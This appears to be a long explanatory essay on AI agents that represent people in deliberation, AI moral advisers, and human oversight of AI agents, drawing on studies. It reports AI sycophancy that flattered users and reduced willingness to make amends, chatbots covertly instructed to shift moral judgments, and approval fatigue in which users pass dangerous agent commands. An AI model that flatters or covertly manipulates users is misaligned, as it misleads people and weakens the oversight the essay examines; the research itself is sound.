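| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
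|---|---|---|
| Alone, from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| Alone, on an outside system that users ran themselves | 0.747 | 107 |
| After interviewing the user about the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote alone in one deliberation began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is", although almost all of those agents had substantial memories to draw on. Longer memories were weakly correlated with less distinctive opinions.

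The most likely explanation is that when a memory doesn't cover a topic, the language model writes what it would have written for anybody. The outside agents probably ran on a wider range of models, so the problem does not seem limited to one model. Some of the sameness may come from the agents' instructions to open with a clear claim.

The comparison rests on only 33 opinions from interviews, though, and on people who chose to join an experimental website. Users who did an interview on a topic may have had stronger or more unusual views about it than other users. Differences among the agents' opinions also don't show that the opinions are accurate, because if 36 users really did agree, their agents ought to sound alike. A better test would be to have users write their own opinions without seeing the agents', then compare the two.

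If the explanation is right, adding more agents won't help. Suppose 100 people are split evenly over the ageing drug and their agents misreport one person in five. If the mistakes are equally common in both directions, ten supporters are reported as opponents and ten opponents as supporters, so the result is still 50 to 50. If the model is slightly biased towards new medicines, its agents might report all the supporters correctly but misreport one in five of the opponents. There are then half as many mistakes, but the drug wins by 60 to 40. With a million people, the margin would be the same and the result would look far more authoritative.

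Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, including the site's own, across ten deliberations. Two AI judges rated how well each statement represented the participants and how easily an official could act on it. The site's method was rated the most representative, but on the five-point scale for how easy the statements were to act on, it scored only 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other. A score of 2 means a statement gives a direction but doesn't say who should do what. People have to be able to act on a settlement, so a country would still have to do most of the hard bargaining.

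The two judges gave statements written by a single model told to be specific scores of 3.9 and 2.9 for being easy to act on. They disagreed sharply about how representative these statements were. One judge found that the specific statement represented participants better than an ordinary AI summary of the same opinions in 26% of comparisons, and the other found this in 87%. No human participants rated the statements in this comparison, so it is hard to know which judge they would have agreed with.

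### Few users make corrections

Habermolt relies on users to notice when an agent misrepresents them. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only eight had revised one.

The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked or cared enough about an experimental website to make corrections. Users may not know about most of the discussions their agents join, so a lack of corrections is weak evidence that an agent represented its user accurately. In a real decision about pensions or medicine, people might check more carefully, but they would also have many more opinions to check.

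In the few corrections they made, users often toned down claims that were too strong, for example by changing "always" to "generally". The developers had told the agents not to hedge or present both sides, which makes opinions clearer but misrepresents anyone who is unsure. Other users added considerations that the agent had left out. One user couldn't understand the opinion written in their name and asked for a simpler one.

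Correcting an agent's memory affects only what it writes later. Opinions it has already submitted to similar discussions stay as they are unless the user finds and changes each one, so users with the most active agents have the most to correct. Low and colleagues want to divide the memory into separate parts and record which opinions each part has influenced.

It is also hard for a user to check whether an agent has represented her opinion correctly. If she has never thought about whether insurers should be allowed to charge people more for refusing an anti-ageing drug, she has no view to compare with the agent's version. If she clicks "approve" anyway, her approval is only nominal. To give real approval, she would have to think the question through, which takes the time the agent was supposed to save her.

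### What makes a representative faithful

Whether that kind of use becomes likely in two years or twenty, someone has to define what it means for an agent to represent a person well. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose an exact test. An agent is faithful if the group reaches an outcome equivalent to the one it would have reached had the person taken part.

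They considered requiring the agent to write exactly what the person would have written. They found this too strict, because spelling and style rarely affect the result, but also too lax, because a small difference in an early round can grow as others respond to it.

Let *ω* be the outcome of a discussion and *Q*(*ω*) a list of how good that outcome is for each participant. The gap between the people and their representatives is

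max *L*( E[*Q*(*ω*) with the people], E[*Q*(*ω*) with the representatives] ).

E is the average over everything that might happen in the discussion, and *L* measures how far apart the two lists are. The maximum is the worst case over a range of decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes. A gap of zero means that, by this measure, it makes no difference whether the people or their agents take part.

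Jarrett and colleagues tested AI representatives using discussions among 2,290 people from the Habermas Machine project. They trained versions of the language model Chinchilla to write a person's critique from the question, that person's opinion and the draft statement. Then they replaced either one person's critique or everyone's with AI-written ones and had the mediator produce a new final statement. With the trained models, participants' estimated agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all.

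One participant wrote that a wealth tax was fine but a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model produced much the same critique. But the participant's critique included the words "as I said earlier", so the point was probably already in the opinion the model was given. Predicting that someone will repeat an objection is much easier than predicting a new one.

The mediator also tended to ignore unusual critiques, so replacing one person's critique with a poor imitation made little difference to the final statement. If a procedure ignored everybody, every agent would count as perfectly faithful. The definition of faithfulness guards against this by taking the worst case over many procedures, but the experiment used only one. The researchers also used a model to estimate how much people would agree with the results instead of asking them. Jarrett and colleagues say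 they built the agents for simulation, to help improve decision procedures before real use, and do not advocate them as substitutes for human accountability.

### If discussion would have changed the person's mind

People often seem to change their views during discussion. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and had not changed in 60%. According to a figure Zaghouani cites, about 70% of participants in Fishkin's deliberative polls change their views when they believe their voice matters. The two figures measure different things.

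This creates a problem for any faithful representative. Suppose a retired teacher opposes the ageing drug because she thinks old people should make way for the young, and she sends an agent to an assembly instead of going herself. If she had gone, she would have heard from a nurse who cares for people with dementia, and by the end she would have supported the drug.

Jarrett and colleagues' test requires the agent to predict this change and support the drug. The teacher then finds that her agent has voted for something she opposes, because of a conversation she never had. If the agent votes against the drug, it respects her current view but fails the test, and the group loses what she would have contributed after listening. A better model would not remove this choice, because what the teacher wants now differs from what she would want after the assembly.

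Many theorists of democracy would say that the main purpose of deliberation is to change the people who take part. *Deliberation as a condition for meaningful participation in health and healthcare research* follows Habermas in describing deliberation as a process in which people question claims, ask for reasons and revise their interpretations together. It contrasts this with collecting people's views on questions that someone else has already framed. Enríquez and colleagues list benefits that researchers have found among participants, including more knowledge of the issue, more tolerance of opponents and more willingness to accept a result they didn't want. An AI agent that deliberates for its user can't learn or become more tolerant on the user's behalf.

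Most people have never taken part in most public decisions. Members of parliament debate without their voters present, and this is still considered deliberation. An imperfect AI representative may be an improvement for someone who would otherwise have no say.

But members of parliament can change one another's minds, and voters can ask them why they changed. Habermolt's agents don't argue. Each one writes an opinion from its memory, may propose a statement, and ranks the proposals by its user's recorded values. Except that it drafts common statements, this process is closer to a detailed opinion poll than to a debate. Low and colleagues mention direct conversation between agents as a possible next step, but some evidence suggests it may not help much. Zaghouani describes a benchmark on which the best method for having several models deliberate did far worse than picking the best of several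 separate answers.

Users might still learn something by reading the winning statement or a summary of what their agents did. Low and colleagues accept that their site can't show whether this happens. When a user changes an opinion, the software can't distinguish between correcting an agent's mistake, being persuaded and reacting to the news. They suggest asking users which it was, and for now they leave open whether agents can change the people they represent.

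### The case for AI as a facilitator only

Enríquez and colleagues think that AI should help people deliberate but never do it for them. In their paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they call deliberation "inherently slow". Understanding other people and revising one's beliefs take work, and in their view people can't shorten that work without losing the changes of mind that make deliberation valuable. They think AI should make it easier to get information, translate, find relevant comments and express oneself, but leave the thinking to people.

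Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested a tool of this kind in a randomised trial. People discussed a divisive political topic online, and in some pairs one person had an AI assistant that suggested other ways to phrase their messages, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Their partners reported better conversations, and both people became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither side's policy positions changed. This is reassuring for anyone worried about manipulation, but it also means the tool did not produce the changes of mind that Enríquez and colleagues value most.

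In another experiment, an AI asked people to explain the arguments for their own position but gave them no new information. Their positions became less extreme, and they felt as much in control as people in the other groups.

It is hard to separate AI that helps people deliberate from AI that decides for them. Enríquez and colleagues accept AI that finds agreement in what people have written, but warn that AI that generates a consensus statement may replace deliberation. The Habermas Machine does some of both, since it writes the statement from people's own opinions and they can criticise it or vote for another. A tool that only selects existing comments may also heavily influence a discussion through what it leaves out.

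Zaghouani proposes letting AI write drafts but giving people more power over them. Every clause would link to the contributions it draws on, and people would have to ratify the final text and could veto it. Each participant could also challenge three clauses per round, or more if their viewpoint was underrepresented. This would make errors easier to catch, but it would take time. A thousand participants could submit 3,000 challenges in a round, and a human spending two minutes on each would need 100 hours to review them.

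People plausibly can't think any faster without losing something, but nobody has measured the limit. In groups using the Habermas Machine, members' views moved closer together in 15-minute rounds, and it is unclear whether they would have moved further, or in a different direction, with a week to think.

If Enríquez and colleagues are right, AI could bring many more people into each discussion without making it much shorter. A person with 80 hours a year to spare could take part in two 40-hour deliberations, however many options appeared. If there were 100 deliberations, an AI representative could handle the other 98 and call her in when a discussion seemed likely to change her mind. To do that, it would have to predict how she would respond to arguments she had never heard, which is the part of representation that researchers have tested least.

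## Whether AI speeds up moral reflection as much as invention

A person can also stay in the discussion and use AI as an adviser while she makes up her own mind. A country can't learn from a forecast who deserves extra years of life, so somebody has to think about it, and people find this kind of thinking hard to hurry. How much time an adviser saves depends on what it does for the person using it.

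A citizens' panel might have to decide whether the health service should offer the ageing drug to people over 80 when there is not yet enough for everyone. A woman on the panel might think it shouldn't, because people over 80 have already had their fair share of life.

### Three ways to help with a moral question

An AI adviser could give her facts and points of view she has missed. It might tell her how much less the drug helps people who start late, and how many people over 80 look after a disabled husband, wife or child. It might describe an 81-year-old man who was ill for most of his adult life and has only recently been well. She could get all this in minutes, whereas a human researcher might have needed weeks to put it together.

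The adviser could instead question her reasons. Does a fair share mean 80 years or 80 healthy years? Would she refuse an 80-year-old a new hip on the same grounds? If not, she doesn't believe that people of 80 have had everything they are owed. She may discover that her real worry is old people keeping the best jobs and houses for another fifty years. An age limit on the drug is a clumsy way to prevent that, so she might end up supporting access to the drug at any age, along with term limits for judges. She may need an evening to answer a question that the AI produced in a second.

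Or the adviser could recommend a conclusion, such as offering the drug at any age but starting with whoever has had the fewest healthy years. She could agree to that in ten seconds. If she agreed only because the adviser had said so, without understanding the reasons, that would be *moral deference*. She would then have little to say when another member asked whether years of depression count as healthy.

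AI saves a person the most time when it gives her a recommendation, but only because she can skip the reflection. When it supplies facts, it saves her most of the research. When it supplies questions, she doesn't have to find the objections herself, but she still has to answer them.

The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an adviser of this kind, an "artificial moral advisor", in 2018. *AI Moral Enhancement* explains that they regard people as poor processors of information who overlook relevant facts when stressed or short of time, and are often inconsistent and biased. Their adviser would take the user's own principles, collect the facts and recommend whatever fits those principles best. For the woman on the panel, it might start from her idea of a fair share and work out which rule follows from it. This would help her if the idea were sound, but it would serve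 her badly if she had never examined it. Giubilini and Savulescu think their adviser could also help people make their principles and judgments consistent with each other.

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant, and Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* describes an expanded version called SocrAI. It would continually question users about whether their facts are right, their concepts clear and their logic valid, to improve their ability to judge moral beliefs. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* says the assistant would have no ethical view built in. That may be hard to achieve, because the choice of questions can favour one side. For example, an assistant that kept returning to the man who was ill for most of his life would be implicitly arguing against the age limit.

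*AI Moral Enhancement* also objects to proposals that treat the AI as an oracle. People have so far improved their moral views mostly by arguing with one another, and an adviser that each panel member consults alone at home takes no part in those arguments. The woman might learn more if the assistant put its question about the hip to the whole panel.

### How AI advice changes moral judgments

People can like an AI adviser very much without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a £97 lottery and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before answering, some discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some chatted with another participant, and the rest had no discussion. The final sample of 572 included the human advisers.

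People who had talked to the AI gave £25.80 on average, those who had talked to a human gave £28.30, and those without advice gave £30.40. These differences could easily be due to chance. Yet people rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The AI also wrote eight times as many words, in conversations about a minute shorter.

The AI may have had little effect because it mostly agreed with people. It affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of the chats, while human advisers did so in 47%. When Maier and colleagues had the same model make the decision on its own, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. But in conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Someone who uses such an adviser to test her views may just get a better-worded version of them.

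An AI's agreement can also do damage. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. One version of the AI tended to endorse whatever the person had done, and the other did not. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

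Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 ordinary AI models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Maier and colleagues object that Reddit users are a harsh standard because they are unusually argumentative. But the human advisers in Maier and colleagues' own experiment were ordinary participants, and the AI still agreed with people more often than they did.

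An AI instructed to change people's moral judgments can do so quickly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly. Each person then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to push their rating towards the other end of the scale, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

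People's average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 where they had been lenient, and was 4.7 two weeks later. It fell from 7.5 to 7.0 where they had been strict, and was 6.8 after the same interval. Ratings of the other four cases hardly changed. The study was small, and only 26 people contributed to the first set of figures. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) likewise reports that more than 30% of participants completely reversed their judgment of a moral dilemma after reading an AI's counterarguments. The researchers did not test counterarguments from humans, so it is unclear how much of the effect was due to the AI.

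### Advice without an argument

If people change their minds because of an adviser's reasons, removing the reasons should weaken the advice's effect. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this with a well-known dilemma. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing the stranger. Most people think pushing him is wrong.

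The 1,269 subjects read advice for or against pushing the stranger, with or without an argument. The researchers told some that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "a moral advisor". The table shows how many then thought it right to push him.

| Adviser | Argument given? | After advice to push | After advice not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
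| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The advice had a very large effect, whether or not it came with an argument. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas unpleasant to think about and welcome any way out. Since this happened with both advisers, people's tendency to follow advice seems to matter more than anything special about AI, although AI does make advice easier to get.

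The experiment, run in May 2023, used answers that ChatGPT wrote in December 2022. Later versions recognise the trolley dilemma and decline to take a side. The same researchers had found similar effects in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), where early versions of ChatGPT argued for or against the sacrifice depending on how the question was worded. For that study, they recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who correctly identified their adviser and the advice.

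Advice moved people a lot in the bridge experiment but little in the lottery experiment. This may be because the bridge dilemma was hypothetical while the lottery involved real money, and people may hold their views more firmly when changing them would cost money. It may also be because ChatGPT gave firm advice about the bridge but mostly went along with people about the donation. The experiments differ in both respects, so they can't show which difference mattered.

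### Reasoning better

People can change their minds without their judgment improving. Teng and colleagues' chatbot made lenient people stricter and strict people more lenient, so it would have pushed two people who disagreed about a case towards each other's starting views. Good reflection would make people respond more to good arguments than to bad ones. The subjects given the bridge dilemma did poorly by that standard, since they responded just as much when they were given no argument.

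*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) comes closer to measuring reasoning. Groups discussed moral questions with a supportive AI teammate, a contrarian one or none, and the researchers scored how well people backed up their claims with reasons or qualifications. The average score was 0.86 with the supportive AI, 0.77 with the contrarian and 0.76 without AI. Only the supportive AI made a statistically significant difference. This is mildly encouraging, but people can give plenty of bad reasons. The result is also a reason to doubt that an AI will improve people's thinking simply by disagreeing with them, though a contrarian isn't the same as a good Socratic questioner.

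People might also reason well only while the AI is there. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that it is easier to use AI to act as if we were more intelligent than to become more intelligent. Someone on a panel might give an excellent speech about healthy years with an AI's help, but be unable to apply the same idea to a new case the next morning. Testing people again later, on new cases and without the AI, would show whether their own reasoning had improved.

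How much people enjoy using an AI is a poor guide to whether it helps them reflect. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes user studies of everyday tasks in which people found an objective AI less respectful than a flattering one. The odds that a user's confidence would fall were also about five times as high with the objective AI as with an ordinary one. Losing confidence may be good for people who were overconfident, but few will appreciate it.

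In another experiment, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an AI for three weeks or did not use one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that people with a flattering AI became slightly more inclined than those with a neutral one to ask AI for advice, relative to friends and family. Feeling understood explained much of this difference, but greater certainty did not.

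A Socratic assistant would have trouble competing with one that flatters its users. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026), which compares several personas for moral assistants, recommends using the Socratic one only when a user asks to explore their values, and switching back to a warmer one afterwards. A Socratic assistant could fare better in a citizens' panel than on the open market, because the panel's organisers can choose the assistant and allow time for its questions.

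Long conversations with an AI don't necessarily involve moral reflection. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real language model use, describes conversations about spending, dating, careers and other personal choices that ran from about ten exchanges to more than 200. Users kept asking whether they were doing the right thing, and the AI kept telling them what they "should" and "must" do. They often adopted its standards without any independent moral reasoning.

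### Why philosophy might fall behind

A society relies on moral ideas that philosophers and others have developed over centuries. Wei Dai, whose worry about human values opened this debate, expects AI to help much less with developing such ideas than with developing technology.

Engineers can test what they make. A badly designed bridge can collapse, and a computer can reject a faulty proof. Developers can use millions of such failures to train better systems. No comparable test shows when an AI has reached the wrong view about whether people over 80 have had their share. If a country acts on that view, the people harmed by it can't point to an experiment that proves them right.

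Developers could get around this if they knew how good philosophy works, because they could then build the method into a machine. Science at least has a mathematical ideal, Solomonoff induction, which considers every explanation a computer could express and favours those that are simple and fit the data. Dai points out that nobody has anything comparable for philosophy. Computers helped earliest with activities that people understood well mathematically, such as chess and scientific calculation, so he expects moral philosophy to be among the last to benefit.

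Metaphilosophy is the branch of philosophy that studies how philosophy works. In the discussion under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Wei Dai (2019) argues that AI probably won't help much with it if people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level. He thinks humanity will probably need at least a hundred years to work out its most important philosophical questions, and perhaps thousands or millions. He accepts that people might get lucky and find that a good future doesn't require so much. More recently he has favoured a long pause in AI development.

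As in MacAskill and Moorhouse's sped-up century, the difference in speed between invention and moral reflection matters even if AI helps with both. If technology advanced ten times as fast as before and moral philosophy twice as fast, ten years would bring a century's worth of inventions but only twenty years' worth of moral thought.

### Replies to Dai

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Wei Dai that technology already advances faster than philosophy, so the question is whether AI makes the gap grow faster. He suspected it might do the opposite, because humans are only just capable of philosophy, while even some animals are capable of a little technology. He thought this might leave more room for improvement in philosophy, but called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong.

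Another reply draws on Timothy Williamson, a philosopher who thinks philosophy is a science in the way mathematics is. He thinks it advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers, and that its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than theirs differ from one another. If so, an AI that is good at other sciences might be good at philosophy too. But a commenter who leaned towards this view added that even a small difference in pace could become a large gap if everything moved very fast. Moral philosophy also mostly lacks the kind of proofs that let mathematicians check each other's work.

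People can often recognise a good moral argument that they couldn't have thought of, just as they can check the solution to a crossword. But to be sure that a chess move is the best one, a player has to consider every reply to it and every answer to each reply, which is as much work as finding the move. Moral arguments may be similar, since another objection can always turn up.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, noting that philosophers need no laboratories. Once there are huge numbers of AI researchers, those working on drugs will often have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover, while those working on ethics can keep going. If an ageing drug needs decades of trials, philosophers might finish long before the biologists. Dai's argument is therefore most worrying for inventions that need few experiments, such as AI companions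 and other software.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could, in principle, build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. One proposal is for human philosophers to grade AI systems on how well they reason and help improve them until the systems are somewhat better than the philosophers themselves. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. Each generation only has to recognise philosophy slightly better than its own, but mistakes can build up. If each had a 95% chance of grading the next correctly, the chance of ten successes in a row would be only about 60%. Fin Moorhouse also doubts that this repeated self-evaluation works well enough, according to the notes for a podcast episode from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

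The other main proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. Some would give more weight to intuitions, for example, and others to simple theories. Developers would see which systems did best on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics or forecasting, and then ask those systems moral questions. This is a clever way around the lack of a test for moral answers, but a style of reasoning that predicts elections well may be no good at ethics.

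Both proposals could also fail if reasoning only makes a set of beliefs more consistent. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that someone with the wrong starting points might reason carefully and stay wrong. A system could start by assuming that only the young matter, remove every contradiction from its views, and still treat people over 80 terribly.

In an exchange with Dai, a researcher working on how to control AI thought philosophical mistakes would probably do only modest harm over the next *subjective* century, meaning a century's worth of thought and change, however many calendar years that takes. On this view, people could control AI first and work on philosophy afterwards. He admitted that some mistakes, such as misjudging how much extinction risk to accept for the sake of speed, could do serious harm sooner.

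This reply is stronger for mistakes that people can undo. A country that wrongly refuses the drug to people over 80 can change its mind in five years, though too late for those who have died in the meantime. It can't so easily take back a grant of rights to a billion digital minds, or a treaty that divides up space. At ten times the old pace, a subjective century would also pass in ten years, and people would then have to make the high-stakes decisions with whatever philosophy they had done by then.

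### Gut reactions as a safeguard

These arguments assume that more reflection is good. A commenter replying to Dai disagreed, arguing that reflection can lead people almost anywhere and that instincts keep them safe. He thought that someone who has a theory that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, but feels in his gut that killing so many people is wrong, should obviously trust his gut.

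Dai answered that instincts are as unreliable in unfamiliar situations as other human values. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to have feelings. May the player switch it off? Does it matter if she saves the game first but never intends to return to it, or if an identical copy is running on the same computer? Most people have little instinct about these cases, or their instincts change depending on how the question is put. Leaving the game on forever isn't a safe choice either, because it might use up resources that could do more good elsewhere. Dai later suggested that instinct and reasoning should check each other.

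Instinct does seem to withstand advice in some cases. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies, with 1,925 people in total, in which advice from ChatGPT worked about as well as advice from an expert. But some decisions were resistant to it, particularly those based on negative emotions. The bridge experiment suggests otherwise. Philosophers often cite that dilemma as a case where horror at killing one person outweighs saving five, yet large majorities favoured pushing after a single sentence of advice. Perhaps people feel less horror when answering a questionnaire than they would on a bridge.

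Faster reflection would affect some gut reactions more than others. Disgust or alarm at a conclusion comes within seconds, so it can keep up with an AI as long as people see each conclusion in plain words. If an argument of forty reasonable-looking steps reaches a horrible conclusion, a person who reads only the last line can still recoil from it.

Other reactions take longer. The woman on the panel might feel comfortable with an age limit of 80 until she visits her father, who is 79, and pictures telling him about it. The argument is the same, but she now notices that it treats him as someone whose life is finished. If the panel had moved on the same afternoon to pensions, housing and inheritance, it might have based three more decisions on the age limit before she had that thought. Her doubt would then be much harder to act on, and she might keep it to herself.

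It would still be a mistake to reject everything that provokes a bad gut reaction. Many people were uneasy about IVF in 1978, and if their unease had prevented its use, many people would never have been born. Forethought's podcast notes also discuss the danger of rejecting an AI's moral conclusions because they seem weird, which could leave humanity permanently stuck with something mediocre. People in almost any earlier century would have found some of today's moral views weird.

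A strong reaction could instead be a reason to wait. If a third of a panel recoils from a proposal that nobody can refute, the members might try it on a small scale, or put it aside for a month and look for the premise that bothers them. They would lose little by doing this with a reversible option, but if the option will soon be impossible to stop, they would have to choose immediately between their reasons and their instincts.

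### Whether a moral view needs time

Someone who hears every relevant argument in one afternoon has, in a sense, all she needs to reach a view. A mathematician can believe a proof without thinking about it for a year. If moral views can be formed the same way, AI could greatly shorten reflection by finding the best arguments and presenting them in a good order.

But besides hearing arguments, people use time to find out whether a view still seems right when they are in a different mood or among people who disagree with it. They see it applied to someone they know. They may also realise that they agreed with a principle only because they had not thought about what they would have to do to follow it. AI can help with some of this by describing cases vividly or simulating an opponent, but it can't give the woman another week in which to be tired, visit her father and argue with a neighbour.

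This suggests that the number and variety of occasions matter more than the time they span. Six conversations over three weeks might do as much good as six over three years. But three weeks is still much longer than the seconds an AI needs to write the arguments.

Time alone may do little to undo a chatbot's influence. In the Hong Kong study, people's ratings had still not returned to their original level two weeks after the chatbot shifted them. The participants had little reason to think about a stranger's promotion again, so they probably did not reconsider their new ratings. A compulsory waiting period could fail in the same way if people spent it thinking about other things.

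Researchers could test how much time helps by giving several groups the same arguments about an unfamiliar moral question and asking for a decision after an hour, a week or three months. The groups with more time would meet again before deciding. Everyone would then face new objections and new cases. If the one-hour groups coped just as well, and were no more likely to regret their decisions a year later, the case for slow reflection would be much weaker. If they did worse, the results would show roughly how long a panel should keep the question of the over-80s open.

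## The argument that faster deliberation hands judgment to machines

A citizens' panel can spend three months on whether people over 80 should get the ageing drug if it has little else to decide. If it faces a hundred such questions, it must take most of the AI's work on trust or leave most of the questions unsettled. A critic can turn this into an argument against the whole idea of faster deliberation:

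1. To match the arrival rate, people have to accept most AI analysis without examining it.
2. Whoever does the weighing that nobody examines exercises the judgment.
3. A settlement has authority only if the people it binds, or officials answerable to them, exercise the judgment.

If all three premises are true, deliberation that keeps pace in this way produces decisions without authority. Those decisions might still be good, but people would have lost what made deliberation worth having.

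### Twenty-nine seconds each

Suppose an official receives 1,000 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day. If she works without a break, she has about 29 seconds for each. At 240 words a minute, she can read about 115 words in that time, which might be enough to learn what the AI recommends but not to judge whether its evidence is good.

If she spent an hour on each recommendation, she would get through eight a day. If 50 of the 1,000 are bad, a random sample of eight has only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. Over a year, she would examine about 2,000 recommendations, enough to learn that the system is wrong about 5% of the time and to decide whether to keep using it. But she would still let through more than 99% of the bad ones.

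The first premise is true of this official, but a government could avoid the problem by hiring 125 officials and having them spend an hour on each recommendation. It could also ask her to decide on rules instead of cases. If the 1,000 recommendations are licence applications that fall under ten rules, she has 48 minutes for each rule, though somebody would still have to sort the applications correctly.

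A society with 100 new options a year also has far more time than this official. It could hold ten citizens' assemblies on each option without taking up much of anybody's year. The premise is more plausible for the analysis behind a single option. If an AI report on the ageing drug rests on 1,000 factual claims, an assembly that meets for 40 hours has less than two and a half minutes to check each one, even if it spends no time on discussion. Members could choose the 20 most important claims and spend two hours on each. But choosing them also takes judgment, and a hurried assembly might ask the AI to do it.

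A country considering 100 options a year could avoid accepting most of the analysis without examining it, but it could hardly do so with thousands of recommendations a day. Even people who have time to examine a recommendation may not do so.

### How people use an approve button

Programmers who work with AI agents approve many machine proposals, sometimes hundreds a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to request approval by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

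A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. How people respond to a bad command is more informative, and Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. By then they were approving dangerous commands about as often as ordinary users approve all commands.

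The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the check had allowed. Adding a person to the automated check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

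People did better with larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. A rejection may only mean that the user wanted something else, but it suggests that they had read the plan. Experience also changes how people supervise. Resilient Cyber reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to check fewer steps and monitor the work as a whole.

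### How often people follow wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured something close to it using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten.

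In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles, and about two-thirds of them could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People without the AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while people with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. People with the AI also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average compared with 65, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

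In a second experiment with 485 people, about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle, almost exactly what the official with 1,000 recommendations has. The table shows how often people who consulted the AI then followed it:

| Time for each puzzle | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (first experiment) | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| No limit (second experiment) | 80.3% | 74.6% |
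| 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% |

People with a 30-second limit followed wrong advice slightly more often than correct advice. This result may be due to chance, since Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit made people less selective about which advice they followed. Even without a limit, people were not very selective. In a third experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback after each answer reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

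Some people who followed the wrong advice would have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a measure that excludes them by counting only the cases where someone first reaches the right answer and then abandons it for the machine's wrong one. It also notes that earlier research disagrees about whether time pressure worsens automation bias, perhaps because the effect depends on the task.

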